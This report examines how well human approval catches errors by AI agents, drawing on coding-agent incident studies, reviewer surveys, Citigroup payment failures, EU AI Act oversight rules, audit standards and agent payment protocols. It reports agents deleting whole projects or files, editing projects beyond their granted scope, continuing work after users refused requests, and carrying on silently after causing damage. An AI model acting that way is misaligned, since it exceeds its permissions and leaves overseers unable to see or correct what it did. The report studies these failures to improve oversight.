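*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from GitHub, where developers post software problems. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

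They judged that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, about three-quarters, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, so nobody was reviewing each action. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports fall in both groups. The reports are much better evidence that people turn approval off than that people read a request and miss the problem.

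Some users turned off a safeguard for one purpose, and this caused problems later. A user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. This resembles an upstream error, except that the user made the mistake. Disabling the protection was reasonable for removing the duplicates, but it was still off when the agent moved on to other work.

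The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people seldom post about refusing a prompt after reading it. They also over-represent damage that is easy to see. In cases where the researchers could tell when the user noticed the damage, 83% had noticed immediately, but people who never notice a problem don't report it. A missing folder is also easier to notice than a payment to a real supplier for a plausible amount. The agents were little help in spotting damage. In cases where their reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

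### The same reviewers over seven months

Following the same people over time gives better evidence of whether their checking declines. *Habituation at the Gate*, which Felder and colleagues cite as evidence of such a decline, analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. The reviews were by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written code changes. The table orders the reviews by each reviewer's experience with agent-written changes and compares the earliest tenth with the latest tenth.

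| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments. In the second half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers were more approving than in the first half, and 28% were less approving. The changes they reviewed didn't get smaller. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

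That comparison rules out general leniency, but it doesn't show whether reviewers became less careful or the agents improved. Attentive reviewers would have produced the same pattern if the agents had improved and the human programmers hadn't. The paper doesn't directly measure code quality over time, but it reports that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. This suggests that better agents aren't the whole explanation. However, each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and many reviewers did too few reviews to separate the two effects well.

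The drop in comments, which the paper takes as a sign of less careful inspection, tended to be larger among reviewers whose approval rates rose more. But people comment mainly when they find something to discuss, so if the code improved, a reviewer who still read every line would also approve more and comment less. The median time between a change's submission and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time was probably waiting, so it is a poor measure of reading time.

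The paper suggests, as one remedy, a second look at reviewers with long runs of approvals. How much a run reveals depends on how common errors are. In the payment illustration, a perfect approver would approve every payment in about 6% of 46-payment batches, because those batches contain no errors. An approver who catches 20% of flawed payments would approve every payment in about 58% of batches. A few fully approved batches in a row would therefore be a reasonable cause for concern, but only at a company that knew roughly how often its agent made mistakes. If the agent got 999 payments in 1,000 right, any approver would fully approve nearly every batch.

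None of these measures shows whether reviewers looked beyond the change under review, which is often the only way to find an upstream error. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that no earlier study had measured how often reviewers of agent-written code mention existing parts of the project outside the change. It uses fixed rules to match names in the comments to the project as it stood before the change, and estimates how many matches would occur by chance. Reviewers can check another file without mentioning it, so such a count would probably understate how often they look beyond the change. For payments, the equivalent would be recording how often approvers open the contract or supplier record.

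### What software practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
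| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

It makes sense for approvers to spend less effort on familiar requests and more on risky ones if they can tell which are which. The Tarnbeck payment would have given them little reason to look closer, because it went to an established supplier and matched an order.

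The interviews give reasons for inattention that usage records can't. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but found that the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read nothing and only tested the result. Dhanorkar and Passi also found developers treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

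Two other accounts describe what agents did after a person's decision. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another person refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The person couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. A finance manager who refused the Tarnbeck payment would need to know that the agent wouldn't put the same invoice into next week's batch with the same supplier record.

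What people say about how careful they are is less reliable than the reasons they give. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests, but only 25.2% said in response to a later question that their attention was limited or had declined. Similarly, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, though 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents had done what they claimed. The paper also cites an eye-tracking study in which people reviewed code differently from how they said they would.

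People can report that they skimmed a request, but they can't report errors they never noticed, so even honest answers leave out the most important number, which is how many errors they missed. Someone who had missed ten upstream errors would say that approval was working well, just as someone who had never encountered one would. The volunteers may also have had stronger views about permissions than most users, since many came through professional contacts and online communities about AI agents.

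### Finding errors in a laboratory's results

Fieldwork can uncover errors that the people involved would otherwise miss. In their Data & Society primer, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh describe following a computational biology team that tests how well agents do ordinary laboratory work. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group.

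The agent's final figures fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed if the team had checked only the output. When the researchers went through the steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The tax codes on the Tarnbeck payment were also right by chance, since the agent had copied them from the wrong supplier's invoices. An approver who checks only results will accept such a method until it gives a wrong result.

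A second task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something earlier has gone wrong. This is a good check because it relies on his knowledge of flies, not on anything the agent told him.

But the plot can look fine when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the legs still alternate in the plot. To catch the error, someone has to compare the labels with the original frames, much as the finance manager would have to compare the payment with the invoice.

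These researchers had advantages that few approvers have. Their job was to find out how agents fail, they reviewed the work after it was finished, and nothing was sent out while they were reading. The cases come from one team, so they show that such errors occur but not how often. They also suggest that agents produce too much text for approvers to read in full. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages at an ordinary speed would take half an hour.

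### Bankers on boredom and review time

Banks are closer to accounts payable, but the evidence from them is thinner. According to American Banker, the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements. Automation bias came first (34%), ahead of misaligned incentives (27%) and a skills gap (21%). The survey recorded opinions about risk, not whether respondents' banks had seen a reviewer miss an error.

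Ryan Hildebrand, the chief innovation officer of Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, said AI output had become so good that he could "see where verification doesn't happen like it should". This was his judgement about where the danger lies. He gave no example of a loan or payment that had gone wrong, though a bank might not disclose one in public comments.

Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, raised the opposite problem, that checking can take too long. In his hypothetical example, an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them, which could cost more than doing the job by hand. He expects commercial pressure to make companies report the three minutes of preparation without the 11 hours of checking.

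A company that leaves out the hours spent on approval may also fail to allow time for them. If the finance manager is given ten minutes to approve 46 payments, that is 13 seconds each, less than the median of 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on the shortest kind of request. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer suspects that incentives matter too, and that people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI and say its work looks good.

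## Payments that passed every human check

Occasionally, an approved error is so large that a court, a regulator or a newspaper reconstructs it step by step. Three well-documented examples come from Citigroup, the American bank group that owns Citibank. None involved an AI agent; people typed the entries, and ordinary banking software processed them. But the accounts describe what people saw when they let an error through and how someone eventually found it, which approval rates can't show.

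### Interest for Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was collecting payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passing them on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of that loan for a share of a newer one, so Revlon had to pay them interest up to the date of the exchange. Revlon found it simpler to pay all the lenders interest that day, although the others weren't due any yet. The interest came to $7.8 million, according to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025).

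Citibank sent the lenders about $900 million. After a trial, Judge Jesse Furman established how this happened, and the Second Circuit's appeal opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), repeats his account almost word for word.

In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, the easiest and perhaps only way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay interest to every lender. Staff had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", an internal account for entries that move no cash. They could then rebuild the loan without the departing lenders.

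Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default because most were meant for outside parties. To override the default and keep the principal in the bank, staff had to enter an internal wash account in the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields. This requirement was in the manual, but the employee who entered the transaction filled in only PRINCIPAL.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review the transaction. The maker, who entered it, and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The checker reviewed the entry and told the approver that the principal was set to go there, and the approver agreed that it looked good.

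The screen supported that belief. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it showed "PRINCIPAL" directed to an internal ledger account, which is what all three wanted to see. The other two fields were also on the screen, but only someone who knew the manual's instruction would have realised that they mattered.

As the checker completed the transaction, Flexcube gave a final warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank and clicked yes. The warning didn't show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. Presumably the same words would have appeared if all three fields had been right, so no one could have used the warning to tell this transaction from a correct one. Showing the total would have made that possible, because the people involved knew that the interest was nowhere near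 $900 million.

### Why three approvals added so little

All three people compared the entry with the same mistaken idea of what a correct entry looked like. The maker-checker control looked strong because they had different jobs and one worked for a different company on another continent, but the correlation between their misses for this error, as used in the earlier formula, was close to 1. They might still have caught a wrong date or interest rate, because they had no shared misunderstanding about those.

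Time pressure may have contributed. The team heard about the transaction around 4 p.m., and Revlon's money arrived at 4:54 p.m. for processing that day. But extra time spent rereading the PRINCIPAL field wouldn't have helped.

A second person could have checked the entry against the manual without first hearing what the maker believed. Comparing the money coming in with the money going out would have been safer still. Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest, so a rule that held any outgoing payment larger than the borrower's deposit would have stopped the transfer, whatever the staff believed about the three fields.

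Commercial knowledge could also have helped if the approver had known that a repayment was about to happen. A full early repayment would have seemed very odd, because the loan wasn't due for another three years, Revlon was widely thought to be insolvent, and shares of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of face value. But the approver thought the repayment was only an internal entry, so had no reason to ask whether it made commercial sense. The finance manager in the Tarnbeck example has the same difficulty.

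Citibank discovered during a reconciliation the next morning that the principal had left the bank. It asked the lenders to return the money, but those who had received about $500 million of it refused, and Judge Furman ruled in their favour. In September 2022, the Second Circuit overturned his judgment and sent the case back, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment.

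### An $81 trillion credit

The Revlon error was hard to see without knowing how Flexcube worked, but in April 2024 Citigroup staff missed one that anyone could have recognised from the amount alone. They credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, Financial Times).

In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions breaches stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't.

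A second official checked the transaction and also missed the error, so the bank processed it at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

Neither the employee nor the official needed to know about earlier steps to spot the error, because the credit was more than 500 times Citigroup's own market value of about $150 billion. A consultant whom Lake interviewed suggested gaps in training, poorly set alerts or a complacent culture, but she was commenting on a news report and had no evidence about what the official did. The official may have checked the account and not the amount, or looked at a long row of zeros without taking it in, as people did with defects in the circuit-board experiment. It isn't clear how the amount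 appeared on the official's screen. The case shows that a second person can miss an error put in front of them, but it doesn't show why the official missed this one.

Citigroup told Lake that a payment of this size could not have been executed, and that its other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank. That is plausible for $81 trillion, but less reassuring for moderate errors. If the employee had left two extra zeros instead, the customer would have received $28,000, an ordinary sum for a large bank and therefore less likely to trigger a limit or stand out in the account balances.

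### Seven hundred warnings about a share sale

In the third case, a sale of shares, the trader who entered the order also confirmed it, so there was no second approver. The case is still informative because the software showed the trader many warnings and then the true size of the order. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined Citigroup's London trading company a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order almost minute by minute.

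On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the risk from a client's order. The order system let traders enter the size of a sale in either dollars or units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a $444 billion basket of orders for 349 stocks.

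The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed had failed that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Several other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

The figure that reassured the trader was just the mistaken entry with a minus sign. The matching purchase order in the Tarnbeck example gives false reassurance for a similar reason.

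Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them without reading the full list. One of those warnings, at the bottom of the list, concerned the basket's total value, but it showed only that the software couldn't find the total because market data was missing.

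The length of the list of warnings was a sign of the error. The soft limit for a single order was $50 million, and the whole intended sale, across 349 stocks, was worth $58 million, so a correct entry should have produced very few warnings, if any. The pop-up didn't point this out, and most of its lines were about individual stocks.

A final confirmation then showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell. The trader clicked "OK". Unlike the Revlon warning, this confirmation stated the amount, but the trader had already checked the size once and seen the expected number. Someone in that position may treat a confirmation as a formality, although the notices don't establish what this trader was thinking.

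### The limits that worked

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system didn't accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

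The seven orders in the second row failed partly by luck, because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. The trading software also helped by splitting the sale into small pieces to spread over the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

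Better limits would have prevented all of this. The company's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. London's hard limit on single orders was $2 billion, which the company cut to $250 million three days after the error. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened that threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

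A hard block isn't affected by fatigue, a long run of harmless orders, or what the trader believes. But it responds only to the quantity it measures. The Tarnbeck payment is for £18,600, a normal amount for an established supplier, and any limit low enough to stop it would probably hold up much of Friday's batch. The automatic comparison of account numbers suggested earlier would be a more useful block for this payment.

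### Errors that began with a workaround

In all three cases, staff were using a workaround or a substitute method. Citibank's staff entered an interest payment as a full repayment because of how Flexcube worked. The $280 went through a rarely used back-up screen. The trader could usually work out the contents of a basket with another tool, but that tool and the price feed were both unavailable that morning.

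Approvers are likely to catch fewer errors in unusual entries. They have seen few correct examples to compare these entries with, and a display that is normally reliable may not be reliable here. An approval request that looks routine gives them no sign of either problem.

The agent in the Tarnbeck example also used a substitute method when it searched for the supplier by name. The agent already has this information, so it could note the substitution next to the payee with almost no extra work, even in an approval request without a full ledger.

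This pattern comes from three cases that attracted attention because they went wrong. Banks routinely use workarounds, and nobody has published how many end in an error. The pattern is a reason to tell approvers about workarounds, but it doesn't show that workarounds cause most mistakes.

### Reconciliation after the event

Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree and investigating any difference. In all three cases, someone found the error through such a comparison after the people responsible had approved the transaction.

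| Error | What revealed it | When | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment | Reconciliation of the previous day's transactions | The next morning | About $900 million had left the bank |
| $81 trillion credit | Account balances | 90 minutes after posting | No money had left the bank |
| Share sale | Expected and actual risk exposure | About 11 minutes after the warnings | The sale was under way |

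The share sale is the clearest comparison, because the same person approved the error and found it. At 09:07, the trader looked at the desk's overall exposure to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected to see a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices, but the desk had a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and it was growing rapidly. The trader realised something was wrong, went back to the order and cancelled it after several attempts.

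The trader caught the mistake because the exposure figure reflected the shares actually being sold, and the trader knew roughly what that figure should be. The earlier check had used a figure that repeated the mistake. Nothing suggests that the trader had become more careful in the 11 minutes between the two checks.

Two monitoring teams responsible for spotting such problems did worse. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading news services to find out why the market had fallen, unaware that their own company was selling. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. Too many alerts, poorly chosen displays and staff busy with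 something else can therefore undermine checks after the event as well as approval.

A reconciliation also works only if the two records come from different sources. The most common kind, which compares a company's accounts with its bank statement, wouldn't reveal the Tarnbeck error, because both would accurately show £18,600 paid to Tarnbeck Electrical Systems, which was the wrong firm.

The company would do better to compare its accounts with its suppliers' statements. Tarnbeck Electrical Services would still list invoice 2093 as unpaid, and Tarnbeck Electrical Systems would have £18,600 that it couldn't match to any invoice. Either discrepancy could lead someone to the mistake, but a clerk might assume that the payment to Tarnbeck Electrical Services was still on its way. If the agent also handled supplier statements, it could assign the Tarnbeck Electrical Services statement to the wrong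 record again and report that the invoice had already been paid.

How much money a reconciliation can save depends on when it happens. The $81 trillion credit was an entry between two of Citigroup's own accounts, so the bank could simply reverse it. The Revlon money had gone to outsiders, and Citibank needed two years of litigation to overturn the ruling that let them keep it. The food manufacturer would be in a better position than Citibank because Tarnbeck Systems is a regular supplier and could, if it agreed, deduct the £18,600 from its future invoices.

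Companies could make some of these comparisons before the money leaves. The manufacturer might email each supplier two days before a payment, giving the amount and invoice number and asking it to report anything unexpected. Tarnbeck Systems could then reply that it had never issued invoice 2093. A supplier might ignore the message or quietly accept the money, so the manufacturer would still need to check the payee.

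### The search for a case involving an agent

Nobody appears to have published a reliable first-hand account in 2025 or 2026 of a person approving a wrong transaction that an AI agent had prepared. Such a case could easily exist without attracting much attention, and companies have little reason to publicise one.

In the closest example, a person caught the error. Accounting Today's *Rogue agents* describes how a woman named Choi asked an agent called TARS to monitor her company's revenue from AI courses. She let it read the data but gave it no authority to act. One firm had bought courses in an unusual pattern, and the agent mistook its purchases for duplicate payments. It recommended refunds and prepared to reverse thousands of dollars of revenue.

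Choi didn't approve the refunds. She said that if she had approved them on autopilot, the client would have received a refund it hadn't asked for, and she would have had an embarrassing conversation. Refunding a duplicate payment is reasonable, but the error was upstream, in deciding that these payments were duplicates. Her refusal shows that a person can catch such an error, though she may have had an advantage over many approvers because the agent was reporting on her own company's customers.

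Published accounts of agents going wrong more often concern damage that the user can't miss than errors that are much easier to overlook, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. For example, ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, describes how a photographer in Greece asked an agent to sort his files and it deleted them all.

Agents may also change which payments people see. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* describes how an agent can validate an invoice, confirm that approvals are complete, check the payment terms and put the payment in a batch before anyone looks at it. People might then handle only the exceptions, such as a change to a supplier's bank account, an unusually large invoice or a new payee. The Tarnbeck payment is none of these, so in a company that worked this way, nobody would have been asked to approve it and its error wouldn't count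 as a failure of human approval.

### Errors that nobody publishes

Each of the three bank cases became public for a reason unrelated to how typical it was. The Revlon details, including the three fields in Flexcube, came out because the lenders refused to return the money and the dispute went to trial. The $81 trillion credit became public ten months later, when journalists saw an internal account of it. The regulators published their notices on the share sale two years after it happened, when they fined the company.

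This selection also makes reconciliation look better than it is. An approved error can become a case report only if somebody discovers it. Later checks revealed all three errors here, but that does not show how many approved errors those checks miss.

Gandel and Franklin note that US banks don't have to tell regulators about near misses, in which a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money, so there are no comprehensive public figures for them. Errors that approvers catch are even less visible, because the checker sends the entry back, the maker corrects it, and outsiders never hear about it.

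An internal Citigroup report counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Former regulators and bank risk managers have said that near misses of that size were unusual in the US industry. But the count is little help in judging how well Citigroup's approvers worked, because it leaves out the errors they stopped. Ten errors would get through if staff made about 1,000 and approvers caught 99% of them, or if staff made only about 20 and approvers caught half.

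## What laws, audit standards and payment protocols require of an approval

Regulators can't see how many errors approvers catch in ordinary work, and rules on approval rarely set a target for this. The rules specify who must be able to intervene, what a reviewer must examine, or what record an approval must leave. An approver can meet many of these requirements and still pay the wrong payee.

### Awareness of automation bias

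The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
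- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The first ability would help most with the Tarnbeck payment. A finance manager who knew that the agent relies on similar names when it finds no VAT number would have a reason to check the payee. A refuse button provides the fourth ability, but a manager who sees nothing wrong has no reason to use it.

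In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it requires providers only to make people aware of the bias, not to reduce it, so a provider might think a warning in the instructions is enough. They argue for a stricter reading because the Act also requires oversight to be effective.

The flight-simulator experiment supports their concern, because training about automation bias didn't reduce errors of omission. Similarly, a warning might do little to help a manager catch errors if they never open the invoice.

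Providers also control only some of the causes of automation bias. They design the screen and write the instructions, but the organisation using the system (the deployer) decides how many requests each person handles and how much time they get. Article 26 tells deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly share the duty. They also warn that a provider could comply by encouraging people to distrust the system, which would lead them to override correct outputs.

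The duty would be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look for signs of inattention in how long people took to decide. The circuit-board experiment showed that these times are weak evidence. Courts may also struggle to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, for example about fairness in hiring. That should be easier for a supplier payment, because the contract usually shows whom the company owed.

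Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because two people who share a mistaken belief can approve the same error, as Citibank's staff did with the Revlon payment.

### Which financial systems the Act covers

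Article 14 would probably not apply to the Tarnbeck payment even if the manufacturer were in France. The high-risk financial uses in the Act's Annex III are assessing people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, but places valuing collateral, monitoring existing loans and handling health insurance claims outside those uses. Its examples don't include ordinary supplier payments. Systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud are also excluded, according to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*.

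Some of the Commission's exclusions depend on a person catching upstream errors. For example, it excludes a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. If the summary omits a diagnosis and the official reads only the summary, the excluded step could determine the decision. The Commission also excludes some customer analysis and pricing simulations because they come earlier in the chain, even though a later step may use their output.

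The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 by an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market when the duties start will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could keep using an older credit-scoring system, without substantially modifying it, and Article 14 would never apply to it.

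### How US auditors judge a review

American audit rules describe a reviewer's work in more detail. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. At larger companies, auditors must give an opinion on internal control as well as on the accounts. Much of the work of auditing internal control concerns management review controls, in which a manager compares recorded figures with what they expected and investigates large differences.

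The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns auditors that a sign-off by itself provides "little or no evidence" that a review works. Nor can they assume that a control works because their other tests found no errors. They have to examine the control directly, including three things that matter for approving an agent's payment:

| What the auditor examines | The question to answer | The Tarnbeck approval |
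|---|---|---|
| Precision | Would the review detect an error large enough to matter? | The manager sees each payment, but compares the payee only with other fields from the same record |
| Competence and authority | Can this person do the review properly? | The manager may approve the payment, but may not know which firm inspected the wiring |
| Information used | Has anyone tested the data that the reviewer relies on? | Nobody has tested how the agent chooses suppliers |

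A review of sales at each branch is usually more precise than a review of the company's total. Precision also depends on whether the reviewer has a good basis for expecting a particular figure and a low enough threshold for investigating differences. In the PCAOB's example, branch managers compare monthly expenses with the previous year and the forecast. The auditor repeats some of their comparisons and checks whether the differences match theirs.

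Audit standards address errors made earlier in the workflow by requiring auditors to test the information a reviewer relies on. If that information is a report from the company's software, the auditor must test the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness as well as the review. The PCAOB criticised auditors who hadn't tested the logic of the queries that extracted the data. It also recommends walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the accounts using the same documents and systems as the staff.

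How well this works depends on what the auditor means by "accurate". The Tarnbeck payment would pass a test that compares the approval screen with the supplier record, because the agent copied the record correctly. To catch the error, the auditor would have to start from the invoice and find the supplier independently.

Sampling can easily miss such errors. In the thousand-payment illustration, the agent picks the wrong supplier about ten times. An auditor who repeated the match for 25 random invoices would have only a 22% chance of finding at least one error. If all ten errors were among the 100 invoices that the agent matched without a VAT number, drawing the 25 from that group would raise the chance to about 95%. So an auditor needs to know when the agent falls back on a weaker method.

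Audit rules also don't cover many errors that a company would want to catch. Auditors look for mistakes that could materially misstate the accounts, and £18,600 may be too small to be material. The payment might not distort the manufacturer's profit, because the company did owe £18,600 for electrical work and recorded the cost under the right code. But the accounts would omit the debt to Tarnbeck Electrical Services and the claim for the same amount against Tarnbeck Electrical Systems.

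### What inspections have found

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year, and for more than a decade its inspectors have criticised how audit firms test management reviews. In 46 of 309 audits from the 2010 inspections (15%), the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The inspectors thought some firms had put too much emphasis on management reviews without considering whether those reviews addressed the risks.

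Protiviti's *PCAOB Issues Staff Update and Preview of 2019 Inspection Observations* reports that auditors were still not properly evaluating the precision of review controls. RSM's *PCAOB staff spotlight on auditor use of data and reports* (2024) lists testing of controls over the data reviewers use among the common deficiencies in 2021 and 2022. Across those two years, 17% of all deficiencies inspectors identified involved too little testing of the accuracy and completeness of data, or of the controls over it.

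Overall inspection results have since improved sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The post questions the 2025 figure because progress would normally slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports improvement across a broad range of firms.

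These figures cover every kind of serious deficiency and measure how well auditors gathered evidence, so they don't show how often a company's reviewers missed errors. A manager might review carefully while the auditor fails to test the review, or the reverse. The PCAOB cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, partly because inspectors can't examine the company's own books. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so their findings may not represent an audit firm's work as a whole.

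### Signed mandates for an agent's purchases

Payment companies are more concerned with proving that an approval happened. Google first published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to let merchants, card issuers and other businesses verify what a person had authorised an agent to buy. It relies on mandates, which are digital records that carry cryptographic signatures. In an invented example, an engineer at the food manufacturer uses an agent to buy a door seal for a freezer. Under the first version of the protocol, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

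1. The engineer tells the agent which freezer needs a seal.
2. The agent looks up the freezer's model number, searches for a matching seal and contacts a merchant.
3. The merchant prepares a cart with the item, price and delivery terms, and signs it as a commitment to supply the order on those terms.
4. The engineer reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it with a key stored on their device. This produces a Cart Mandate.
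5. A separate Payment Mandate tells the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether a person was present. The issuer can ask for further proof of identity.
6. The merchant's payment processor collects the money, and the merchant sends the seal.

If the agent looks up the wrong freezer in step two, the merchant will sign a cart with the wrong seal and the engineer may sign it too. Every signature will be valid. In simplified form, the check is

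```
verify(public key, cart, signature) = valid or invalid
```

Checking the signature shows whether the holder of the matching key signed this exact cart and whether anyone has changed it since. The check doesn't use the engineer's request or the freezer's model number, so it can't show whether the agent chose the right seal.

The protocol also allows purchases when nobody is present to approve the cart. The person signs an Intent Mandate beforehand, with limits such as a maximum price, permitted products and an expiry date. The mandate includes the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language, which gives the person a chance to notice a misunderstanding. But as with approving a plan, the agent may still choose the wrong product later. Software can easily check that a seal costs less than £200, but it needs reliable data about both the seal and the freezer to check that the seal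 fits.

A signature like the merchant's could still prevent some upstream errors. If suppliers signed their invoices, including their bank details, the manufacturer's software could compare the signed account number with the one in the payment. That would have stopped the Tarnbeck payment, provided the software could reliably link the signature to Tarnbeck Electrical Services.

### Approval according to risk

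To limit the number of approval requests, some companies set different rules for different actions. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends sorting actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. An agent can take low-risk, reversible actions by itself. It can take medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed, but must get approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. For a payment, the size of the possible loss is an obvious measure of impact.

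AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests, as a starting point, that agents can read data without approval, one person should approve low-risk changes, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Stricter approval could mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. If nobody answers in time, the system should pass the request to someone else or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

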